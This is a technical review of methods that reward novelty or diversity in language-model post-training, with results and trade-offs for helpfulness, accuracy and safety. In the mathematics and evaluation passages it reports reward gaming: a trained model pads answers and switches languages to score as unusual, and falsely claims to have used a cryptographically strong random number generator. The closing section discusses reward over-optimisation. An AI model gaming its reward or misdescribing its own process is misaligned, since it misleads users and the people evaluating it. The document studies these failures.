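# Rewarding language models for novelty: how it is done, and what it costs in helpfulness, accuracy and safety

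## Likelihood, preference training and the loss of variety

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response ends. The early stages of training teach the model to continue text, and the later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions. The later stages also usually leave it giving much the same answer each time someone asks the same question.

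Some researchers have tried to counter this by adding a novelty term to the training objective in the later stages. The term favours unexpected, unusual or varied responses, and a coefficient λ, the novelty weight, sets how much it counts. Variety is useful because someone who asks for ten story ideas or scientific hypotheses gains little from ten versions of the same one. But a response can also be unusual because it is false, useless or harmful, and a score for unusualness rises in those cases too.

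### Training on likelihood

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses ordinary text, much of it from the web. At each position the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, so in logarithms

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π stands for the model. The negative of this quantity is the surprisal of the response. Likely text has low surprisal, unlikely text has high surprisal, and likelihood training minimises the average surprisal of the training text.

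A model trained this way need not write predictably. If it matched its training text perfectly, it would produce rare continuations, including junk, as often as people wrote them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, answers in two sentences.

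Those later stages are called post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the likelihood loss but replaces web text with example prompts and good responses. People wrote most of the early examples, but other language models now generate many of them. Because the model learns to imitate the examples, training on a narrow set tends to narrow the range of its responses.

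### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers, which someone has to write. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier, and preference training uses these judgements. As Lambert explains, SFT updates the model token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also includes examples of what to avoid. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

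RLHF begins with a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that annotators will prefer the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a gap of two points to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

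Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. The model under training is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient β controls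 how heavily that shift is penalized.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that moves too far from that text can get high scores for poor responses, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty is also meant to preserve variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

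How well it can do the second job depends on β, as the exact solution makes plain:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response about 1.1 times as often as the other. With β = 0.05 the ratio is about 7, and with β = 0.01 it is about 22,000. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy choose one response almost every time because of a trivial difference in score, which may be only annotator noise. When two responses score the same, the optimal policy keeps the ratio they had under the reference model. The objective does not reward more variety than the reference model already had.

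Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward of a response becomes β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the recorded comparisons:

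−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Training widens the gap between them, with the greatest weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, keeps the reinforcement learning but makes it cheaper. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO does without this critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. In the usual form each response i receives an advantage

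Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage. The rewards can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Suppose four solutions score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the two correct solutions earn the same credit whether they take different routes or match word for word. A novelty term can change that.

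### How much variety disappears

People suspected that RLHF narrows a model's output before anyone had measured the effect carefully. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, one with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by RLHF at β = 0.05. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to reference summaries more often than it preferred the SFT model's. This was true for both Reddit posts and news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data. In a parallel test of instruction following, RLHF generalised much better than SFT to the hardest new type of task, instructions with several dependent steps.

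To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, correcting for length, and computed the average distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Both measures fell sharply under RLHF. In experiments with a second model family, OPT, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's word-sequence score fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and its embedding distance fell from 0.45 to 0.06. A third measure, based on how often outputs contradict or entail one another, did not change meaningfully for LLaMA but fell for OPT. The loss of diversity was much smaller when they compared summaries of different posts.

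Kirk and colleagues tried several values of β and found that a higher β lowered the diversity of summaries of the same post and generally lowered quality too. In theory, a higher β should restore some variety by strengthening the KL penalty. The experiment does not refute the theory, because the exact solution describes an optimum that a real training run may not reach, but raising β seems to be an unreliable way to increase variety.

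Their diversity findings also come only from summarisation. Their initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference, which they attributed to using measures designed for short texts. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did find a loss of diversity in instruction following. For Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, RLHF on instruction data raised the average similarity between responses to the same prompt from 0.68 to 0.77 while the reward-model score improved.

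Kirk and colleagues took the SFT model as their starting point, so they could not measure the diversity lost during SFT itself. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the pretrained model. They traced Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from every stage, across 15 tasks. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT. It lost another 4 percentage points during DPO and regained 4 during the final reinforcement learning, ending with 38% of the original diversity. The version trained for direct answers lost 38 points during SFT, 23 during DPO and 5 during reinforcement learning, ending with 34%.

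Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing largely to data. The reasoning version learned from the outputs of only two teacher models, while the direct-answer version learned from a wider mix. The two training sequences are partly dependent, because SFT for the direct-answer version started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint and recovered some of the variety that checkpoint had lost. Even so, the evidence no longer supports blaming preference training alone for the sameness of modern assistants.

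Counting distinct words can miss this loss of variety. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's vocabulary became more varied than the base model's, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ordinary GRPO training. The average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended prompts, dropped from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of distinct four-word sequences barely changed.

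Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of instructions with checkable format rules, 83% of the drop remained after they removed the incorrect outputs. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one programming benchmark. Stories have no correct answer to filter by, but a judge model preferred the post-trained versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although the stories had grown more alike. Restoring all of the base model's variety would also bring back its errors and weaker prose.

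### Novelty, diversity and surprisal

Writers on the subject use "novelty" and "diversity" loosely, and a reward for one need not produce the other. Take the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey kitten" and four answers, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Surprisal | Share of the other three answers that differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky | 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 2/3 |
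| Smokey | 1 in 16 | 4 bits | 2/3 |
| Isobar | 1 in 4,096 | 12 bits | 1 |
| Fzqv | about 1 in a million | 20 bits | 1 |

Surprisal measures how improbable a text is under a given model. It is easy to compute but does not measure quality. In the table, the jumble of letters scores highest, and a change of spelling doubles the score of "Smoky" without adding an idea. Novelty, in the sense people usually care about, is how unusual a single response is compared with some background, such as the model's habitual answers or what others have already written. "Isobar" is the only plausible example of novelty in the table. Surprisal is one of several rough estimates of novelty.

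Diversity is a property of a set of answers. The last column uses Li and colleagues' definition, which scores each response by its average distance from the others in its group. In their example, two of four programming jokes play on the double meaning of "bug", so those two score 2/3 each and the other two score 1.

If training teaches the model to answer "Isobar" every time, diversity falls to zero, but each response still carries 12 bits of surprisal under the reference model, so a reward based on that quantity stays high. Under the newly trained policy, the surprisal of "Isobar" is close to zero, so any surprisal figure should state which model it was computed under. A model can also be diverse without being novel, for example by answering "Smoky", "Ash", "Misty" and "Shadow" in turn.

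A single method can involve both novelty and diversity. Sun and colleagues reward the policy for reaching unfamiliar contexts as it writes, which is a kind of novelty, but evaluate it by the diversity of ten responses to one prompt. Their reward is the reward-model score, minus the KL penalty, plus a weighted bonus for unfamiliarity. Adding such a bonus is reward shaping in the loose sense of adding terms to the reward to steer what the policy learns. In reinforcement-learning theory, the strict sense covers only additions that leave the best policy unchanged. Most novelty terms don't meet that definition because they are meant to change which responses the trained model gives.

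The harm such a change does depends on the part of alignment examined, and the three parts that matter most for novelty rewards are helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Helpfulness is whether a response does what the user asked, and preference judgements measure it most directly. Factual accuracy is whether the response's statements are true. The variety of human beliefs is a poor guide to accuracy because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, nobody wants a model to assert a misconception in half its answers just because half of all people believe it. Uniformity can be just as bad. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the majority view of 16 answers made every model less accurate than a single answer, because the models had converged on the mistake. Safe behaviour includes declining to help with dangerous requests.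 Variety has little benefit there, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon in 15 samples out of 16 has still given the instructions once.

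## The case for putting novelty in the reward

Training a model to predict likely text, and then to give responses people prefer, doesn't directly reward originality. Advocates of novelty rewards think this explains much of the sameness in assistants' answers. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) uses a standard definition of creativity, which requires both value and originality. An ordinary preference score measures value at best, so on this view a developer who wants originality has to reward it as well.

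In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) base a similar argument on the training objective. Without the KL penalty, a policy could maximize its reward by always repeating one top-scoring response, even if several tied for the top score. Developers cannot simply raise β, the weight on the penalty, to prevent this, because that would pull the policy toward the reference model, which fits human preferences less well. Lanchantin and colleagues want equally good responses to be equally likely, which ordinary training does not encourage.

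Better annotators would not solve the problem, because a reward model usually scores each response separately and so gives the same story the same high score the first time and the sixteenth. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that common evaluations have the same flaw, since a model can do well on accuracy or win rate while repeating one good answer. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's name, birthplace and job, more than 10% of the people it invented were named Astrid. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model produces less likely tokens, did not help, because quality fell sharply.

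The case is most direct in fiction. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows one family of models from pretraining through each later stage, treats shifts of theme, swings of emotion and breadth of style as part of the writer's task. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) make diversity the main objective and treat quality as a minimum requirement, whereas much earlier work only tried to keep the variety a model had before post-training.

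### An early remedy for "I don't know"

The idea is older than RLHF for language models. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) studied small chatbots trained on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. When asked "How old are you?", one model ranked "I don't know" first and "Twenty-five" far below it. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data and fits almost any question, so it scores well under a likelihood objective.

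Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for replies that are common whatever the question. With x for the message and y for the reply, the score is

log p(y | x) − λ log p(y).

At λ = 1 this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which measures how much more likely the reply is given the message. Suppose, with invented figures, that "I don't know" has a probability of 1 in 10 after this question and 1 in 20 in conversation generally, while "Twenty-five" has 1 in 50 after the question and 1 in 5,000 generally. The question makes "I don't know" twice as likely and "Twenty-five" a hundred times as likely, so "Twenty-five" scores higher, at 6.6 bits to 1.

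Li, Galley and colleagues applied this objective only when choosing replies from models trained in the ordinary way, because training with it would have meant retraining the network for every value of λ. On Twitter conversations, a version that reranked the ordinary model's candidate replies raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words from 0.107 to 0.270. Its replies also overlapped more with replies written by people.

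Their penalty on probable text fell on fluent replies as well as generic ones, a problem that later novelty rewards share, and their model tended to pick ungrammatical replies. Keeping λ below 1 should in theory have prevented this, because the first term penalises bad grammar more heavily than the second rewards it, but it did not. They therefore limited the penalty to the first few words of a reply or used the reranking method instead.

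### A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar text

Modern methods put novelty into training itself, and the most direct way is to add a bonus to the reward. Sun and colleagues call their version curiosity-driven RLHF, or CD-RLHF. They took the idea from reinforcement-learning research in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations it has seldom met. In CD-RLHF the situation is the text written so far, and the reward at token t is

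rₜ = rₜ(external) + λ · rₜ(curiosity).

The external part is the usual RLHF reward. To compute the curiosity part, a small network takes a numerical representation of the text so far and the token just chosen, and predicts the representation of the text with that token added. The bonus depends on how wrong the prediction is:

rₜ(curiosity) = 0 if the token was the policy's most likely choice, and otherwise ½ ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖.

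The prediction network keeps learning while the policy trains, so text that the policy frequently produces becomes easier to predict and earns a smaller bonus. A response's surprisal under a frozen reference model stays the same no matter how often the policy repeats it.

Under the rule about the most likely token, about a fifth of tokens are eligible for the bonus. When Sun and colleagues extended it to every token on the summarisation task, diversity hardly changed but the reward-model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. They also had to give the bonus a low weight, because raw curiosity values were much larger than the external reward.

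With the top-choice rule in place, CD-RLHF improved diversity over ordinary RLHF in all eight comparisons, which covered four models on two tasks, and the reward-model score never fell by more than 0.03. For Gemma-2B summarising Reddit posts, the share of distinct word sequences rose from 0.2132 to 0.2839, and the reward-model score rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

The policy had trained against that same reward model, so the score by itself is weak evidence of quality. MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by GPT-4, is a better check. All four models trained on instruction data scored higher on it with CD-RLHF than with ordinary RLHF. Gemma-2B, for example, went from 5.35 to 5.68. So rewarding novelty need not make answers worse, at least for small models and a modest bonus.

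The responses became more varied mostly in wording. Across the eight comparisons, the distinct-sequence measure improved by 9% to 40%, whereas the average similarity in meaning between responses fell by only 2% to 6%. We would expect this from a bonus on individual tokens, because a model can earn it by choosing a less obvious synonym. CD-RLHF also recovered only part of the diversity that RLHF had removed. The Gemma-2B summariser had scored 0.4041 on the distinct-sequence measure after supervised fine-tuning, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models generally remain less diverse than the fine-tuned ones.

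### Originality and relevance in one score

A curiosity bonus still relies on a separate reward model to judge whether the response is good. Franceschelli and Musolesi tried to avoid that model with CoVO (Context-based Value and Originality), a score that uses only probabilities a language model can compute. They derive it from the same mutual information that Li, Galley and colleagues used.

Give each term of the mutual information its own weight:

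λ₁ log p(y | x) − λ₂ log p(y).

The probability of a response without any prompt, p(y), is awkward to compute with a model built to answer prompts. Bayes' theorem replaces it:

log p(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | y).

Substituting and collecting terms gives

(λ₁ − λ₂) log p(y | x) + λ₂ log p(x | y) − λ₂ log p(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it makes no difference when comparing responses to that prompt. Writing λ_v for λ₂ and λ_o for λ₂ − λ₁ leaves the CoVO score:

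λ_v log p(x | y) − λ_o log p(y | x).

The first part stands for value, and it is high when someone who saw only the response could work out the request. The second part stands for originality, and it is the surprisal of the response multiplied by λ_o. If the request was for a sonnet, an easily recognisable sonnet scores well on value, and one that is also unusual scores well on both.

Franceschelli and Musolesi make three adjustments to turn this into a usable reward. They average over tokens so that length does not dominate. They also divide each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same position, so the most likely token adds nothing to originality and a token half as likely adds one bit before averaging. Finally, they append a question such as "How would you describe this text?" before computing the probability of the prompt, because a model that has just finished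 a poem is unlikely to write out the original request next. They do all the scoring with a frozen reference model and train the policy on the resulting reward with GRPO.

The derivation also exposes a weakness. Franceschelli and Musolesi set both weights to 1 in their experiments. With exact probabilities, the score then reduces to

log p(x | y) − log p(y | x) = log p(x) − log p(y).

For a given prompt, only −log p(y) varies, so the highest-scoring response is the text that is rarest overall, even if it is unrelated to the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that equal weights optimise this quantity, though they present it as a way of combining value with originality. In the notation of the older objective, equal weights mean λ₁ = 0, which removes the term meant to protect grammar.

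In practice, the CoVO score is approximate because of the averaging, the rescaling and the added question. These approximations keep the value term from cancelling out, so only experiments can show whether that term keeps responses relevant to the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi report gains in both value and originality on poems, mathematics and a set of open-ended prompts. If these gains hold up, the method is attractive in practice because it needs neither human comparisons nor a reward model.

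### Giving more weight to unusual good examples

Preference training can also favour novelty without adding anything to a reward. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed how much each training comparison counts. They first tried reinforcement learning with PPO, but their pilot runs were unsuccessful, and they thought a robust reward model for creative writing was hard to build because people judge writing so differently. They then used DPO with comparisons between human-written stories.

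Their method, Diversified DPO, multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each pair by the deviation of the preferred response:

loss = δ(y_w) × DPO loss(x, y_w, y_l).

The deviation δ is the average distance between that response and all the others to the same prompt. If one preferred story has a deviation of 0.6 and another 0.2, a mistake on the first counts three times as much. The weight never changes which response in a pair is preferred, so a bad story gets no credit for being unusual. Weighting is therefore a more cautious way to encourage novelty than a bonus, but it can only encourage kinds of originality that already occur among the preferred examples.

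Chung and colleagues trained models on stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories that were about as diverse as a set of human-written ones and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the much larger models tested. The method needs at least three responses to a prompt, because with only two, each is equally far from the other. Quality dropped when prompts had too few responses, but a small change to the objective or a better selection of examples fixed this.

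Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight from one score to four. They argue that diversity is only one aspect of creativity, which psychologists usually define by novelty, surprise and quality. Their method, CrPO, uses

loss = [λ_d δ(y_w) + λ_n ν(y_w) + λ_s ξ(y_w) + λ_q γ(y_w)] × DPO loss(x, y_w, y_l).

Each score applies to the preferred response, and they rescale all four to run from 0 to 1:

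- Diversity, δ, is the average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt. With λ_d = 1 and the other weights at zero, CrPO becomes Diversified DPO.
- Novelty, ν, starts from the average distance in meaning between the words within a text. The score is the absolute difference between that figure and the same figure for the set of preferred responses.
- Surprise, ξ, is the exponential of the response's surprisal under a separate model, Gemma-2-27B.
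- Quality, γ, is the score from an existing reward model.

The novelty score takes an absolute difference, so a text whose words are unusually closely related can score as high as one that brings together distant ideas.

The training data may matter as much as the formula. Ismayilzada and colleagues assembled MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as inventing uses for a rope or metaphors for hot tea. At least two people rated each response. From the English part, they built 42,058 preference pairs, using only responses whose raters all agreed. These ratings measure creativity, whereas ordinary preference data mostly records which answer people found more helpful. A model trained on the new pairs using DPO with no extra weighting gave more novel, diverse and surprising output than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0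 Flash. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit just by asking annotators to rate creativity.

With the weighting added, most CrPO models beat plain DPO on novelty, diversity and surprise without a large loss of quality, and the model trained with each score did best on that score. However, the tests for novelty, diversity and surprise used the same formulas as the training, so they show mainly that the optimisation worked. On NoveltyBench, which has its own measures, CrPO models gave the most novel answers, but a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher on quality.

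One of the test prompts asked models to complete "At a sleepover we". In a published set of answers, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o all described building a fort out of pillows or blankets. The CrPO model trained for surprise answered, "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland." That answer is clearly more unusual, but whether it is better is a matter of taste.

Ismayilzada and colleagues had 15 people make 320 blind comparisons between CrPO models and four baselines. The participants preferred the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to every baseline. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse, which is consistent with a trade-off between quality and creativity.

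However, the test was small, with only four sentence-completion prompts and 20 pairings of models. If the comparisons were split evenly, each pairing had only 16. The raters saw responses that had already ranked among the model's top four on an automatic creativity score, and they were told to judge only creativity. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.463, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The result supports the claim that people notice the difference in creativity, but it is much weaker evidence about how useful the models' answers would be.

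Lanchantin and colleagues leave the DPO loss unchanged and alter the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. A setting ρ defines a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, each covering ρ percent of the range of scores. The training pair is then

y_w = the most diverse response in the high group,
y_l = the least diverse response in the low group.

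At ρ = 0, DivPO reduces to the usual practice of contrasting the best response with the worst. A response can count as diverse because it has high surprisal, contains rare words or stands out to a judge model. DivPO's responses were up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO's when the task was inventing people. When the task was suggesting keywords for stories, diversity rose by up to 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

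### Multiplying quality by diversity

The best evidence for rewarding novelty comes from DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which Li, Zhang and colleagues developed at Meta. It works within GRPO, and the reward for response i is

r(x, yᵢ) × Div(yᵢ),

where r is the quality score and Div is, as before, the share of the other responses in the group that differ from it in meaning.

Suppose a model produces four correct solutions to a mathematics problem, three using algebra and one using geometry. Ordinary GRPO gives all four a reward of 1, so none has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from them. Under DARLING, each algebraic solution differs from one of the other three and gets 1/3, while the geometric solution differs from all three and gets 1. The mean reward is 1/2, so training makes the geometric solution more likely and the algebraic ones less likely. A wrong solution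 would get 0 however unusual it was.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide which responses differ in meaning, using 1,000 pairs that people had labelled as equivalent or different. It agreed with the human labels on 78% of pairs held back for testing. They also dropped the step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division magnifies meaningless differences when a noisy reward model gives several responses nearly the same score.

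They trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses to each prompt. They measured quality with the creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard and EQ-Bench, and with AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. The last column below gives the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers |
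|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely responses | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, no further training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
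| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely responses | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

On the smaller model, plain GRPO raised win rates but lost more than half the distinct answers. DARLING kept them all and won more often. With DARLING, the larger model produced more distinct answers than before training. Rewarding responses for being unlikely under the policy worked less well than rewarding differences in meaning, which suggests that the choice of novelty measure matters a great deal. DARLING also kept its advantage over GRPO when Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2.

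The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the diversity reward, because DARLING also changes GRPO by dropping the division by the standard deviation. On the smaller model, that change alone raised GRPO's AlpacaEval score from 48.7% to 52.6%, so the diversity reward accounts for only about 2.6 of the 6.4 points between DARLING and GRPO. On Arena-Hard, the adjusted GRPO scored 68.1%, indistinguishable from DARLING's 68.8%. But it still gave only 2.28 distinct answers, so the recovery of variety depends on the diversity reward. These results suggest that DARLING restored variety without lowering the win rate, and perhaps raised it slightly.

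#### Adding against multiplying

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the two scores are multiplied. For comparison, they put quality and diversity on a common scale and added them:

| How the 8B model's reward combines the scores | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.74% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
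| Quality + diversity | 53.17% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.15% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

Multiplying the two scores did better than adding them on AlpacaEval and about equally well elsewhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues preferred multiplying mainly because it avoids matching the scores' scales and tuning a weight between them. Both versions scored slightly below plain GRPO on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding, but the margins of error overlap.

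Multiplication does not remove the question of weight altogether. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between reward-model scores, so one could add a constant c to every score without changing which responses the reward model prefers. The product would change, because

(r + c) × Div = r × Div + c × Div.

The extra term is an additive diversity bonus with weight c, so with a raw reward-model score, the balance between quality and diversity depends partly on where the scale's zero is. This problem does not arise in mathematics, where a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1.

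#### Mathematics

Mathematics provides a cleaner test because software can check the answers, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two base models from the Qwen3 family on 10,000 problems, using a new classifier to detect different solution strategies. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct. A model with a wider range of approaches should do better on pass@128.

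On four sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.4% pass@1 after GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING. Its average pass@128 rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, pass@128 rose by 10 points and pass@1 by less. The gains were largest on the hardest set, from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where the larger model's pass@128 rose from 34% to 50%. Three of the four sets contain only 30 problems each, so the figures for individual sets are rough, but the average improved for both models.

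Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement in single answers to exploration. A policy that keeps trying different methods during training is more likely to find a good one, which training can then reinforce. If they are right, a diversity reward can be useful even to someone who reads only one answer.

The result again depended on the type of diversity rewarded. Replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other response contained lowered average pass@1 on the smaller model to 22.5%, below plain GRPO. The model had found an easier way to produce unusual word sequences. It switched languages, or finished the problem and then added remarks about how hard it had been. In one solution, it gave its final answer and then discussed what it had learned and how it would rate itself.

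#### How far the evidence reaches

The count of distinct answers deserves some caution. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the classifier that NoveltyBench uses for scoring, so the policy was in effect rewarded for something close to what the benchmark measures. The mathematics results and the judges' win rates do not have this problem.

The extra variety can include explanations that the user asked the model to leave out. In one published example, the user wanted the name of one shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, and explained each choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as usefully different because the reasons differ.

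The original model chose 53 every time it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, while the trained model gave 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of those four answers, the trained model claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it did not have. Its answers became more varied partly because it made up a source for its numbers, and neither the quality score nor the diversity score measured whether that claim was true.

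#### Later versions

Researchers have kept comparing responses within a group but changed how they measure difference. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which give higher scores to sets whose members are unlike one another. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos measure features that a reader of fiction would recognise. Their method, DivLM, first trains a model on 18 million tokens of creative writing, then applies GRPO with a reward that adds diversity to quality once a story meets a minimum standard.

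The diversity part averages four scores, for genre, style, tone and names. A judge model sorts each story into one of nine genres, three styles and three tones. In a group of nine stories, each earns full marks for genre if every genre appears once. The fourth score falls when the names of characters or other entities recur in the rest of the group, which discourages overused names such as Astrid. The judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time, close to the 92% agreement between people. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, DivLM scored more than 9% higher on diversity measures, on average, than alternative methods while preserving overall quality.

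Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used word counts and distances between embeddings to evaluate the finished stories, but they left both out of the reward because a model can learn to exploit such measures.

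## The case that a novelty term invites over-optimisation

A model can learn to exploit a reward model's score as well as measures of variety. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its score is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law predicts problems for any proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

On this view, a novelty term worsens over-optimisation in two ways. It gives the policy a second proxy to exploit, since surprisal and embedding distance only approximate the novelty people value. It also pushes responses towards unusual text, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

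The evidence comes from studies of ordinary preference training. None of them included a novelty term, so applying their results to novelty rewards is an inference.

### Measuring the damage

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

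They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the policy itself to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

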